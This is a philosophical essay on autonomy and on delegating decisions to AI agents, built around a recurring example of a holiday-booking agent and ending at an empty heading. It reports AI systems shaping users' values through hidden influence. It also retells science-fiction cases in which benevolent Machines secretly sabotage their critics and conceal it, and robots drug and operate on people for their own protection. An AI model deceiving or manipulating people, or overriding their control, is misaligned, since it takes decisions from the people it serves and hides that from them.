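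Bernard Berofsky and others ask whether a person can deliberate rationally and respond to reasons. They don't require her to approve of her desires or to hold a particular position in society. Ana passes this test, because she would think again if the resort doubled its prices or an old friend begged her to come to the mountains. But beaches and mountains are both sensible places for a holiday, and an agent can replace one reasonable taste with another without damaging anyone's ability to reason. The agent also controls many of the reasons that reach her. If the huts installed heating last year and the agent never mentioned it, Ana's judgment is sound but she is applying it to a poor selection of facts.

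Changing a few details of the case separates the four tests.

| Ana's situation | Frankfurt | Christman | Oshana | Responding to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If she learned the history, she would shrug | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| If she learned the history, she would feel used | Autonomous, at least until she learns it | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| She would shrug, but the company could stop her from travelling anywhere else | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
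| She would shrug, but no reason could now make her reconsider the beach | Autonomous | Doubtful | Doubtful | Not autonomous |

The last row is doubtful for Christman and Oshana because both also require some competence in reasoning. In the first row, Ana passes every test, so anyone who still thinks she has a complaint will have to base it on what the agent did to her rather than the condition it left her in.

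### Informing, shaping and manipulating

Informing someone changes what she believes about her options and leaves her to work out what she wants, whereas shaping her preferences changes what she wants, whether or not anybody intends it. Laitinen and Sahlgren follow the philosopher Daniel Susser and his colleagues in defining manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

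If the agent tells Ana that a hut has a leaking roof, it informs her. If the huts are full one summer and it books her a week by the sea, where she discovers that she loves swimming, it has helped shape her tastes without doing anything underhand. If it has learned that she is easily discouraged when tired, and so waits until Friday evenings to give her the mountain weather forecast, it is manipulating her even if the forecast is accurate. As Laitinen and Sahlgren note, manipulation does not have to involve deception. It also differs from coercion, which takes away a person's options without interfering with her reasoning.

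Whether a program can manipulate anyone is less clear, because it may not intend anything. Some theories of manipulation require an intention, while others require only carelessness about whether the influence gives people good reasons. On the second kind of theory, the company could be manipulating Ana without having planned to change her tastes. Laitinen and Sahlgren avoid the difficulty by comparing AI systems to clocks. A clock has no duties, but people ought to be able to tell the time from it, and the clockmaker has a duty to make that possible. Similarly, an AI system should be one that doesn't manipulate people, and those who design, sell and use it have a duty to ensure this.

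Steering people is sometimes meant to help them. Laitinen and Sahlgren list four conditions it should meet: the person faces a substantial harm or loss that somebody could prevent, the interference is very likely to prevent it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and no milder method is good enough. They add that whoever does the steering should openly give their reasons when asked. If Ana had a weak heart and the agent steered her away from high passes, it might meet these conditions, though telling her about the danger would usually be milder. Steering her towards whatever is easiest to book fails the first condition because it doesn't protect her from anything.

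Laitinen and Sahlgren are not very worried about recommendations, since Spotify does not force anyone to play a song by suggesting it. They think that even continuous, personalized suggestions can support autonomy, provided that they are clearly presented as suggestions and include meaningful alternatives. Their main concern is that recommendations are usually based on what people click on and don't reflect what they would like to want. A gaming addict who is trying to stop may keep being shown new games, and a "do not show me this kind of content" button would help him.

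It would not help Ana, because she likes the content. The agent presented every beach as a suggestion, and she could have declined any of them. But she never saw where the suggestions were taking her over five years. A system can therefore be open about each recommendation while its overall influence stays hidden.

In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, the philosopher Prunkl divides autonomy into agency and authenticity, which requires that a person's beliefs and values be her own. This distinction helps explain how someone can keep control of her choices and still object that her tastes are not her own. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he wants. She keeps her autonomy because she asked him voluntarily and knew what she was asking for. Prunkl thinks the same is true when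 people delegate tasks to AI, and that depending on a machine is not a problem in itself. The dependence must be legitimate and morally defensible, but this standard leaves much open to argument.

This is a good defence of Ana's decision to delegate her holidays. But suppose John always bought whatever was nearest the till, and after five years Sarah had come to like it. She never agreed to let him shape her tastes when she let him choose her groceries. Prunkl does not defend this kind of influence, and says recommenders undermine autonomy when they manipulate people into spending more time on a platform than they would approve of on reflection. Prunkl also argues that the damage doesn't come from a system's ability to operate without supervision. A travel agent who kept promoting resorts could have changed Ana's tastes in the same way, though probably less efficiently.

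### Values that change without anyone noticing

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, apply this distinction to single areas of life. A person can govern herself well in general but lose her autonomy in the area where an AI system advises her. In each area, they look for skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgments, and for authentic values, which are values she has formed for herself.

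Besides the loss of skill, their account of competence covers knowing when to stop trusting a tool. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to recognize when a patient's movement is spoiling a scan. AI systems usually give no such signal, so users often trust them too much or too little. If the agent's advice about huts is ten years out of date, it will sound just as confident as its advice about beaches.

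Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They worry that AI systems produce changes that people don't notice, and they cite two experiments.

Vicente and Matute (2023) had people classify medical images with help from a biased AI system. These people made more errors of the kind the bias would produce than people who had no help, and they kept making more errors in a second task without the AI. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that was biased one way or the other. Participants' posts tended to follow the assistant's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when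 it did not.

These experiments show that people can absorb a bias without noticing its source, but not that their deeper values changed. Misclassifying an image is a mistake rather than a new value, and many people hold their opinions about social media fairly loosely. Buijsman and colleagues postulate the larger claim that small shifts add up over years of use. Studies that measure how AI conversations distort users' values come closer to testing it.

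Their minimum condition also seems too weak to explain what is wrong in Ana's case. She could become aware of the change by reading the agent's log, but she has no reason to look. Requiring people to actually notice such changes would exclude too much, since hardly anyone notices when she starts to like olives or picks up a friend's turn of phrase. Ana's case is different because the influence all ran in one direction, and that direction suited the supplier. This could happen without anyone planning it. Buijsman and colleagues cite work by Kasirzadeh and Evans, who found that recommender systems readily promote polarizing political content early on because this makes users more likely to accept later recommendations.

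Buijsman and colleagues consider a change of values more worrying than a loss of competence. People can recover a skill, sometimes just by no longer using the system. If Ana's agent broke down, she could relearn how to telephone the huts in an afternoon. But she wouldn't want to, and because her present taste feels like her own, she wouldn't think anything was wrong. Buijsman and colleagues also think that people from outside the West are at particular risk, because language models mostly reflect Western values.

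One remedy Buijsman and colleagues propose is "positive friction", which means designing a system to slow people down at points where they ought to reflect. Once a year, for example, the agent could show Ana how her holidays have changed and ask whether she is happy with that. They admit that researchers still need to test how well such measures work. Ana might click through the question without thinking about it, as people do with cookie notices.

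They would also like systems to adapt to their users' values, rather than users adapting to the system. In Ana's case, the agent would need to know which of her values to adapt to. It will keep booking beaches if it follows her present tastes, but following the tastes she had five years ago would overrule what she now sincerely wants. It could suggest a week in the mountains, explain why, and let her find out whether she likes it, though she may well still prefer the sea.

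## What deciding for yourself is worth when the result is the same

Suppose Ana's agent doesn't change her tastes and picks exactly what she would have picked. Many people would still say she gives something up by letting it choose. The business school Esade claims in *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy* that people who accept the comfort of personalized recommendations give up "the intrinsic value of deciding for ourselves", but does not explain what that value is. We can look for it by holding the result fixed and seeing which reasons for wanting to choose remain.

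### Gifts, careers and votes

In *The Significance of Choice*, his Oxford lectures from the 1980s, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished three values a choice can have for the person who makes it.

A choice has instrumental value if it makes a good result more likely. Scanlon orders his own dinner because he usually knows what he will enjoy. At an exotic restaurant he might do better to let his more sophisticated friends order for him, so the instrumental value of choosing depends on how well others could choose for him. If Ana's agent predicts her preferences perfectly, choosing for herself has no instrumental value and takes her time.

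A choice has representative value if the result expresses something about the chooser. Scanlon called this "demonstrative" value in the lectures, but he later changed the word. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to get something she likes if she chose it. Choosing it himself shows that he spent time on it and remembered her tastes. He also wants to furnish his own apartment and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented graduate student might do it better.

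A choice has symbolic value if losing it would mark someone as incompetent. When adults normally decide something for themselves, taking the decision away from one of them implies that he isn't capable of making it. Scanlon might risk a worse dinner by ordering for himself, to avoid showing his friends how little he knows about food.

| Decision | Instrumental value if a machine picks the same thing | Representative value | Symbolic value |
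|---|---|---|---|
| A gift | None | Mostly lost | Little to lose |
| A career | None | Partly lost | Lost if other adults still choose their own |
| A vote | None | Lost, for those who care about taking a side | Lost if only some people stop voting, unclear if everyone does |

A husband's AI agent might buy his wife the same scarf he would have chosen after an afternoon in the shops. The scarf fits what he knows about her, because the agent went through his messages and photographs to choose it, but it doesn't show that he spent an afternoon thinking about her. If he hopes she won't ask how he found it, he probably thinks the choosing mattered. A sceptic can answer that he only fears her disappointment, and that a couple who both used agents and didn't mind would lose nothing. That may be so, but they would then value presents more as they value groceries, for their use rather than for the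 thought behind them.

Careers are a harder case. Suppose the agent tells Ana that after two years of trying different jobs she would settle on nursing. It is right, so she skips the two years and starts training. Nursing suits her values just as well as if she had found it herself. Ten years later, after a bad week, she asks herself why she became a nurse. Scanlon observes that people can ask why they made a past decision, and whether the reasons still seem good enough, because they think of the decision as a response to their own assessment of the reasons. Ana never assessed the reasons. She could read the agent's reasons now and might well agree with them. But if she had done that before enrolling, she would have been taking advice and making the choice herself.

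Some of the agent's decisions may also have no right answer. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, borrows from Nozick the idea that the good things in life often have no single correct ranking. If nursing and carpentry are good in different ways and neither is better, the agent cannot recommend nursing as the right answer, only as the one Ana would have picked. That prediction may be accurate, but its authority comes entirely from a choice she now never makes. This also gives some content to Raz's independence condition by identifying decisions that only the person's own answer could settle.

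A vote has tiny instrumental value because one ballot almost never decides an election. If the town's system could predict every ballot, it could declare the winner without an election, and no candidate would do any worse. Residents would no longer take a side in public, which some of them would miss. How much symbolic value they lost would depend on who stopped voting. Taking the vote away only from people over eighty would plainly insult them, and they would have a strong complaint about being excluded. Residents would have a much weaker complaint if a machine took over from everybody at once, because voting would no longer be the normal standard and nobody would fall below it.

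### Judgment as a muscle

Scanlon looks at individual choices, whereas Mill looks at what years of choosing do to a person. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they choose. Someone who follows custom makes no choice, so he gets no practice in telling what is best or in wanting it. Mill compares these powers to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. In his view, a man who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while one who chooses it himself has to observe, work out what will follow, decide, and have the firmness to keep to his decision.

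Mill accepted that a person might follow a good path without choosing it, but he asked what such a person's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases and say prayers. He thought replacing the people of his day with these machines would be a considerable loss, even though he considered those people poor specimens of what humans could become.

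If judgment were valuable only because it leads to good decisions, a perfect machine would make it obsolete. So Mill has to say that good judgment is worth having even when nothing depends on it. Many people value physical strength this way and lift weights to maintain it, but they don't conclude that they should plough by hand when a tractor could do it. Mill's argument gives Ana a reason to make enough decisions to stay in practice, and she could do that while letting the agent manage her savings.

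Ana might not even need real decisions to keep her reasoning in practice. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others*, a paper that rejects the idea that autonomy is valuable in itself, argues that reasoning is a mental activity, so even a slave with no real options can do it. On that view, Ana could solve chess problems or plan imaginary careers. This seems a poor substitute for what Mill had in mind. Someone who imagines turning down a well-paid job never has to live without the money, and keeping to a decision takes no firmness when it has no consequences.

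### The value of saying no

Being ordered to do what you were about to do anyway is the closest ordinary case to having a perfect machine decide for you. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) discusses Amartya Sen's example of a Sunday on which you decide to read Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*. Sen thinks that if someone then orders you to read it, you are less free than you were, but freer than if they had ordered you to read the reminiscences of a matinee idol.

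The philosopher Thomas Hurka's theory of choice can explain why you lose something even with the first order. He values choice as a form of agency, by which he means having a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. If Ana picks one savings plan out of five, she is responsible for having that plan and for not having the other four. If someone assigns her the same plan, she is responsible for neither. Hurka says that a person with ten options can reject nine of them, which a person with only the best option cannot do.

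One instruction from Ana to the agent may change more of the world than a week of her own effort would. If only causal impact mattered, using the agent would increase her agency. Hurka's argument counts against delegating only if she must have intended, in some detail, the facts she brings about. When she asks for a good savings plan and the agent picks the third of five, she intended to have a good plan but did not reject the other four.

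Gustafsson doubts that turning things down is worth much. An employer might tell a worker that she may keep her salary or take any lower one, with no pressure to take less. She can now turn down a great many salaries, but it is hard to believe that this adds anything valuable to her life. The example is awkward for anyone who objects to perfect machines, because once Ana knows which plan is best for her, the other four are like the lower salaries.

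Gustafsson thinks that freedom of choice has no value of its own at all, and argues for this with an insurance policy.

- Sensible people can disagree about whether to buy the policy or go without. If free choice is valuable in itself, then having both options is better in that respect than having to buy.
- Now add a third option, which is to get the policy free. This removes nothing, so the choice among all three is at least as valuable as the choice between buying and going without.
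- Every sensible person would take the free policy. So the choice among all three is no more valuable, as a choice, than having the free policy as the only option.
- It follows that someone who can only take the free policy has a more valuable freedom of choice than someone who can only buy. But neither of them has any choice.

Hurka would reject the third step, because he thinks options nobody would take still count. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, who proved a similar result earlier, think "the value of free choice" refers to two things: having options that would suit different reasonable people, and having a significant decision to make. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns as soon as we combine the two into one overall value.

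Someone who cares about significant decisions could instead reject the second step. Adding the free policy keeps both old options but turns a real decision into a formality. Gustafsson objects that the free policy might be only slightly better than the others, so losing a significant decision would make people worse off overall for having gained a good option, which he finds incredible. But people who feel uneasy about perfect machines already believe something close to this. When an agent marks the best of five plans for Ana, she can still choose any of them, but she has very little left to decide.

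Ian Carter, who denied that republicans had found a separate kind of freedom, also thinks that freedom has a value of its own. The philosopher Michael Garnett explains that Carter distinguishes the specific value of a liberty, such as the value of being able to practise a religion, from its non-specific value, which it has simply as liberty. If Carter is right, Ana loses something when a plan she would never want disappears. A common argument for this is that people don't know what they will want later, so they are better off keeping their options open, just as cash is more useful than a voucher for one shop. But if the agent knows what Ana will want for the rest of her life, a voucher for the right shop would serve her as well as cash, and Carter's claim would need a different argument.

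Gianfranco Pellegrino rejects Carter's claim. In his view, freedom adds no value by itself, but some actions are valuable only if people do them freely. An apology that a court orders, for example, is worth much less than one that somebody offers. This view fits Scanlon's cases better than Carter's does, because it explains why it matters who chose the anniversary present but hardly matters who chose the pension fund.

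### Whether somebody has to bear the decision

Ana's agent makes decisions about her own life, whereas judges and doctors make grave decisions about other people's lives. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that giving these grave decisions to AI risks degrading human dignity, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. She thinks someone who faces life in prison, or whose insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for that particular life. She calls this "bearing the moral weight" and considers it part of what Darwall calls recognition respect, which people can claim simply because they are human moral agents. She thinks AI cannot give it, because AI has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share our vulnerability.

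The parent who wanted a clerk to resent had suffered a bad decision, but Susienka thinks that even a defendant who receives a just sentence lacks something if nobody had to look at him and decide. Her other complaint, that AI judges him by statistics about people like him, is weaker. A doctor who tells a patient her chances also relies on what happened to other patients, and a perfect machine would, by assumption, have got the individual case right.

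Susienka thinks the judge loses something too. A judge who has to send a third shoplifter to prison for ten years may begin to doubt the law, whereas a program will apply it until somebody changes it. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, Susienka fears that citizens who hand over such decisions will stop feeling responsible for their society. This is a good reason to keep judges, but it depends on the results eventually differing. Although the program matches the experts today, in twenty years human judges might have helped to get a cruel law repealed.

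Susienka's argument seems to allow a judge to read the program's reasons, agree with them and pass the sentence herself, because the judge would be endorsing the decision as her own. But Susienka doubts that judges who could override a program would often do so. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people in this position become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

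Susienka would not prevent people from having AI judges if they want them, for example because their country's courts have a history of bias. This is a large concession in a contented town, where everyone might want an AI judge. The residents could give up their own claim to a human decision by choosing one, but the human judge would still lose her part in making it.

John Danaher, who worried that citizens could not understand algorithmic government, sees some advantage in giving machines the hardest decisions. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices like that of a doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator. People sometimes persuade themselves that such a choice was not really tragic, sometimes delegate it, and sometimes make it and bear the psychological consequences. Delegating to a colleague may mean that the colleague loses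 sleep instead, but delegating to a machine reduces this burden. Danaher argues that we get this benefit only if we accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the result. Most writers on "responsibility gaps" try to close them, but he thinks some are welcome.

Scanlon felt a mild version of the same reluctance. If a friend and a stranger applied for the same job, he might prefer someone else to choose, so that the outcome would not reflect how he weighed merit against loyalty.

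Susienka and Danaher agree that grave decisions weigh on people, and disagree about whether that does any good. A widow may take comfort from knowing that a doctor agonized over her husband's case, though she probably has no right to the doctor's distress. But a hospital where nobody is troubled by having too few ventilators may be slower to buy more. If the two patients have equal claims, there is no right answer to find, so the machine's accuracy doesn't matter and tossing a coin could give the doctor the same relief.

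### The case that nothing is lost

Gerald Dworkin argued in a 1980s essay that more choice is often no better than less. Choosing takes time and effort, and it makes people responsible for things that used to be bad luck. Now that prenatal tests can detect genetic disorders, for example, parents who decline testing may face blame for having a child with a disorder, or pressure to choose differently. Dworkin accepted that people often have good reasons to want a choice, but denied that an extra option is always worth having for its own sake.

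Wall values autonomy but agrees that more options are not always better. Some options are so enticing that people abandon plans they care about, as sailors did when they heard the Sirens. People also need to be able to close off options, for example by marrying. These arguments support offering Ana five savings plans instead of fifty, but they give less support for offering her only one, especially if somebody else chooses it.

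Sarah Conly defends much stronger interference in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people want to be healthy and to have enough money in old age, but psychological research shows they are reliably bad at choosing the means. She concludes that a government may ban cigarettes or compel people to save, as long as the measure serves people's own long-term goals, works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to achieve those goals. Since everybody makes these mistakes, she sees no insult in correcting them.

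Scanlon accepts some paternalism on similar grounds. He thinks it is likely to seem justified when people risk a very serious loss, their own choices protect them poorly, they lose little representative value, and the tendency to choose wrongly is so common that the law does not treat any group as inferior. He considers the freedom to drive without a seat belt trivial. By this standard, compulsory saving could be acceptable, but a compulsory career would take too much representative value from people.

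A perfect machine would remove the practical objection to Conly that officials don't know people well enough to choose for them. But she justifies interference by the better results it brings. If Ana would have picked the same plan anyway, forcing it on her improves nothing and has some drawback. Under Conly's argument, then, no one has a reason to take the choice from Ana, though she would have little reason to miss it.

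*Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* argues for the welfarist view that choosing matters only through its effects on well-being. In its example, a woman has tried many relationships and jobs without finding one that suits her. She knows of studies showing that experts choose more satisfying marriages and careers for people than people choose for themselves. She refuses the experts' help and ends up twice divorced, in a job she hates, and drinking. When a friend asks whether she finds anything of value in her life, she answers that at least she brought about the disaster herself. The paper argues that nobody could take this as more than a bitter joke, and concludes that her autonomy has no value for her.

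Another woman, B, already likes her fiancé and her job, and experts could improve on them only slightly. If she refuses their help, the paper attributes this to her attachment to what she has and her doubt that experts know her well enough, both of which are concerns about her well-being.

A's story shows that autonomy doesn't make up for a ruined life, but autonomy could still have some value that the ruin outweighs. The paper says that bad choices are worse for us the more they are our own. If so, good choices may be better for us the more they are our own, and deciding for ourselves would matter most when things go well. The paper doesn't consider a tie, in which the experts would give B exactly the life she would have chosen. Her attachments and doubts would then no longer explain a refusal. Experimenters can test whether people will pay to make the decision themselves in such a case,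 but a welfarist could call the payment a mistake.

People who agree that only well-being matters can still disagree about whether deciding for yourself is valuable when the result is the same. Wall treats autonomy as one ingredient of well-being, along with such things as knowledge and achievement, and thinks it makes a person's life go better whether or not she wants it.

### A person who chooses never to choose

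Suppose Ana is thinking clearly and under no pressure when she tells her agent to make all her decisions from now on, including those about her job, friends and meals. She can still override it but never intends to, and her life goes just as it would have if she had made the decisions herself.

Welfarists have to say that she loses nothing and saves a lot of time. According to the paper about A and B, she also remains autonomous, since she authorized the arrangement freely and can withdraw. But if only her well-being matters, it would have been just as good for the company to take over her decisions without asking, provided she never noticed and came to no harm. Welfarists can reply that companies that don't ask usually do harm, but this case involves none. They must either accept the takeover or find a reason for requiring her permission that doesn't depend on results.

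Carter's view also implies that Ana has lost no freedom as long as the override works, because all her options are still open. He values having options, whereas Mill and Hurka value using them. Hurka would have to say that Ana performed one very large act and then almost stopped acting. On Scanlon's account, Ana's decision to hand everything over might express her as fully as a nun's vow of obedience does, but the presents she gave afterwards would express her much less.

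Wall distinguishes a life in which someone keeps making her own decisions from a life she merely chose at the start, and he counts only the first as autonomous. He finds Mill torn between the two, because Mill believed that Mormon women entered polygamous marriages freely but also that those marriages put them in chains. Wall can accept ordinary marriages as compatible with autonomy, because they close some options but leave the couple plenty of decisions to make. Ana has every option but makes no decisions, so Wall must say that she is missing something good, even though nobody took it from her and she doesn't want it back. That would not entitle anyone to stop her, though Mill thought that friends could argue and plead in such cases.

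## Thought experiments about perfect guidance

So far, whether Ana loses anything by never choosing again depends on which theory of choice we already accept. Several writers have invented cases like hers to see how people react before they start theorizing. But it is hard to tell whether people are reacting to the guidance, because most of these cases also contain something else frightening.

### The whispering earring

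The blogger Scott Alexander published the story closest to Ana's in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012). A magical earring whispers advice to its wearer, always beginning "Better for you if you...". The advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself, though not always the best possible, and it aims only at her happiness. The earring starts with major decisions and moves on to bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually it dictates single muscle movements, which she carries out by reflex. In the records of 274 wearers, nobody regretted following its advice, and most became rich and much loved. But its first advice to everyone is to take it off, and the priests who prepare dead wearers for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with deliberation, has wasted away. A sage questions the earring for two hours and recommends locking it in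 a vault.

In Alexander's story, the earring is honest, its advice is sound, its wearers are happy, and nobody has to wear it. Readers are still meant to be horrified. If that reaction is right, a life without regrets can lack something important, even when the person living it could have stopped using the earring at the start.

However, readers may be horrified only by the brain damage. An early commenter on the story found it reassuring, because anyone can see that people should avoid a device that leaves them brainless. The commenter suggested a subtler case, glasses that make good choices attractive. To the wearer, a trustworthy business partner looks well dressed and salad tastes amazing, and she can set the strength of the effect on a dial from 0 to 1. She still makes every decision as she sees fit, so it is much harder to say what the glasses take from her. They shape her preferences,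 as Ana's agent shaped Ana's preferences about holidays, but the wearer knows this and controls the dial.

Another commenter didn't object even to the brain damage, and asked why it mattered who was living such a happy life as long as somebody was. Scott Alexander replied by asking whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, took over their goals and lived a better version of their life. *Contra the usual interpretation of the Whispering Earring* develops the commenter's side. If a wearer has lost her neocortex but still loves her family and likes the same breakfast, her memories and personality must be stored somewhere, and only the earring could hold them. The earring may therefore have moved her mind to better hardware. On this reading, the opening warning resembles informed consent, because some people would regard the move as death and others would not.

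Even if her brain is undamaged, she may have stopped doing something worth doing. Someone objected in the discussion of the essay that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the program Stockfish, he would win more games but play less chess. This is close to Hurka's reason for valuing choice. The essayist answered that people who enjoy chess should play it, and people who only want to win should use the program. That answer works for chess, but it is less clear which parts of life someone would care about only for the result.

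The earring's aim of making its wearer as happy as possible is also a problem. In the discussion of *Sadly, the Whispering Earring*, a post about using the chatbot Claude as a diary and planner, one commenter pointed out that the earring will change a wearer's personality if a different one would make her happier. Another commenter thought a good earring would help people keep their sense of self if they wanted to, but that would not protect someone who has stopped caring about it.

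The earring's record is also less impressive than it sounds. As with Ana's savings agent, its advantage over the user grows as the user's own judgment declines, so after thirty years it could give mediocre advice and still never be wrong.

### Machines that look after everyone

Two older science fiction stories apply the idea to whole societies. In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines run the world economy so well that war and unemployment have ended. When small faults appear in production, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin realizes that the Machines are causing them on purpose, to remove their opponents from influential jobs with as little harm as possible. The Machines must protect humanity, and they have concluded that it would suffer without them. They keep this secret because knowing it would hurt people's pride.

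Asimov's Machines are benevolent and their results are good. The world's leader is still horrified that humanity has lost control of its future, while Calvin thinks this may be wonderful. She argues that humanity never had that control, because economic forces and wars that nobody understood had always decided its future. She is right that no individual has lost control of the economy. But people used to be able to argue about how to run it, and the Machines are quietly removing those who would start the argument.

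In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids follow an instruction to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work and forbid anything that might injure anyone. They drug people who are unhappy about this, and operate on the brains of those the drugs don't help. After their inventor tries to stop them, they operate on him and he wakes up grateful. The main character, a salesman named Underhill, sees this and assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy, although he has nothing left to do but sit with his hands folded.

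Williamson describes a world in which everyone's safety is guaranteed, and he makes the reader dread it. If that dread is justified, people can be unfree under guardians whose only aim is to protect them. But the story can't help us choose between theories of freedom, because even Hobbes would say that Underhill is unfree. The humanoids prevent him from doing what he wants, and he pretends to be satisfied out of fear.

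We can remove the frightening part of each story and see what remains.

| Story | What makes it frightening | The case without it | What someone could still object to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whispering earring | Withered brains | The wearer stays healthy and follows every whisper | She hardly makes any decisions |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Deception, and the removal of opponents | The Machines publish their reasons and leave their critics in their jobs | Few people could tell whether the reasons were good |
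| "With Folded Hands" | Force, drugs and surgery | The humanoids help only people who ask | People have little to do that a humanoid would not do better |

The remaining objections are real but much weaker. A reader disturbed by Williamson's story might still be happy to own a humanoid that did the ironing and then left.

### The Tale of the Slave

Robert Nozick, who thought a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, also wrote a story in which masters become steadily kinder. Nozick (1974), in *The Tale of the Slave*, asks you to imagine being the slave in nine successive cases:

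1. A brutal master beats you whenever he likes.
2. He beats you only for breaking stated rules.
3. He shares things out among his slaves according to need and merit.
4. He wants only three days' work a week.
5. He lets you work in the city for wages and takes three-sevenths of them, though he can change the share, call you back in an emergency, and forbid risky hobbies such as mountain climbing.
6. He lets his 10,000 slaves, except you, vote on all these matters.
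7. You may join their discussions, but still can't vote.
8. They promise to count your ballot if they split 5,000 to 5,000, which has never happened.
9. They put your ballot in with theirs.

Nozick then asks which step made it no longer the tale of a slave. Your treatment improves over the series and you gain a voice, but somebody else always has the final say over your life. He expects you to find no step that frees you. According to Essential Scholars (2023), he wanted to conclude that having a say in a democratic state doesn't help, since only the majority's decision carries weight. The contented town is roughly at case 3, with an operator who allocates school places on good grounds. If Nozick is right, giving the parents a vote would only replace one master with thousands.

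But failing to find the step doesn't prove there is no difference. We also can't say which lost hair makes a man bald, though some men are bald and others aren't. Feser (2011), in *Nozick's Tale of the Slave*, objects that the ending looks like slavery only because Nozick leaves out crucial moral facts. He changes the story so that the 10,000 free you. If you then agreed by contract to live under their rules, the same rules would no longer seem to make you a slave.

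In both of the last two cases, your ballot decides the result if the others tie and otherwise makes no difference. Any set of ballots therefore produces the same result in case 8 as in case 9, and you have the same influence in both. If case 9 still seems freer, it must be because the others now treat you as one of them, instead of rewarding you for your useful contributions.

Republicans would say that this equal standing matters, and that Nozick tells the story from only one side. By case 9, each of the other 10,000 is as much subject to your vote as you are to theirs, so it is hard to say who the master is. But the majority could still forbid you to climb mountains, so on Pettit's account you would also need courts and other ways to challenge its decisions.

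### The man who never had to step in

Harry Frankfurt, who said that a free person wholeheartedly wants the desire she acts on, also challenged the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he describes a man called Black who wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. Black watches Jones make up his mind and will step in only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Black can tell because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions. If necessary, Black will use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

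In Frankfurt's example, Jones does what he would have done without Black, and for the same reasons. Most readers agree that he deserves the same praise or blame as he would if Black had not been there. If they are right, people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* makes the point with John Wilkes Booth, Abraham Lincoln's assassin. It would be absurd to stop holding Booth responsible if we discovered that somebody had been waiting to force him to shoot in case he changed his mind.

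A republican would say that Jones is unfree in this case, because Black has standby control over him. This doesn't contradict Frankfurt, because the two are answering different questions. Frankfurt asks what led Jones to act, and Black's plan played no part in that. The republican asks who would have got his way if Jones had decided differently. Frankfurt grants what the republican needs when he says that what Jones does "is not up to him". Jones therefore has every reason to object to Black's control, even though he can't use it as an excuse for what he did.

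Changing who would have stepped in changes one verdict but not the other. Frankfurt says in a footnote that anyone who dislikes Black can replace him with a machine programmed to do the same, or with natural forces that nobody designed.

| What would have stepped in | Is Jones responsible? | Is Jones dominated? |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Yes | Yes |
| A machine that Black programmed and controls | Yes | Yes, by Black |
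| Natural forces | Yes | No |
| A guard whom Jones hired and can dismiss | Yes | No |

Ana's agent could work like Black in Frankfurt's thought experiment, blocking a savings plan only if she was about to choose foolishly. If she always chose sensibly, she would deserve full credit for her savings. But whether she was free would depend on who could switch off the block.

Some philosophers resist Frankfurt's conclusion. Steward, in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, argues that acting means using a power one could have left unused, so Jones did have an alternative. A republican can accept this, since Black would still have controlled what Jones ended up doing. Pettit's earlier work makes it harder to separate responsibility from freedom from domination. According to *A Theory of Freedom* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he once tried to unify the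 different kinds of freedom as fitness to be held responsible. By that standard Jones looks free. Pettit's later account of free choice leaves free will aside, which makes it easier to say that Jones is responsible but dominated.

### The experience machine

In Nozick's most famous thought experiment, a machine gives you satisfying experiences without the real world. It stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which you plug in for life, forget having done so, and have experiences as good as you like. Friendly beings from another galaxy look after the machines, and everyone else may plug in too, so nobody needs you outside.

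Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, which would give them any experiences they wanted. If they are right to refuse, then how good a life is for the person living it depends on more than how it feels from the inside. The argument is usually an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about reality because it is worth caring about.

This is a reason not to judge lives by contentment alone, but it has little bearing on delegation. Ana's savings are real, unlike the friend in the machine. A person could refuse the machine because she wants real friends and still let an agent choose which real people she meets.

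### What people say when researchers ask them

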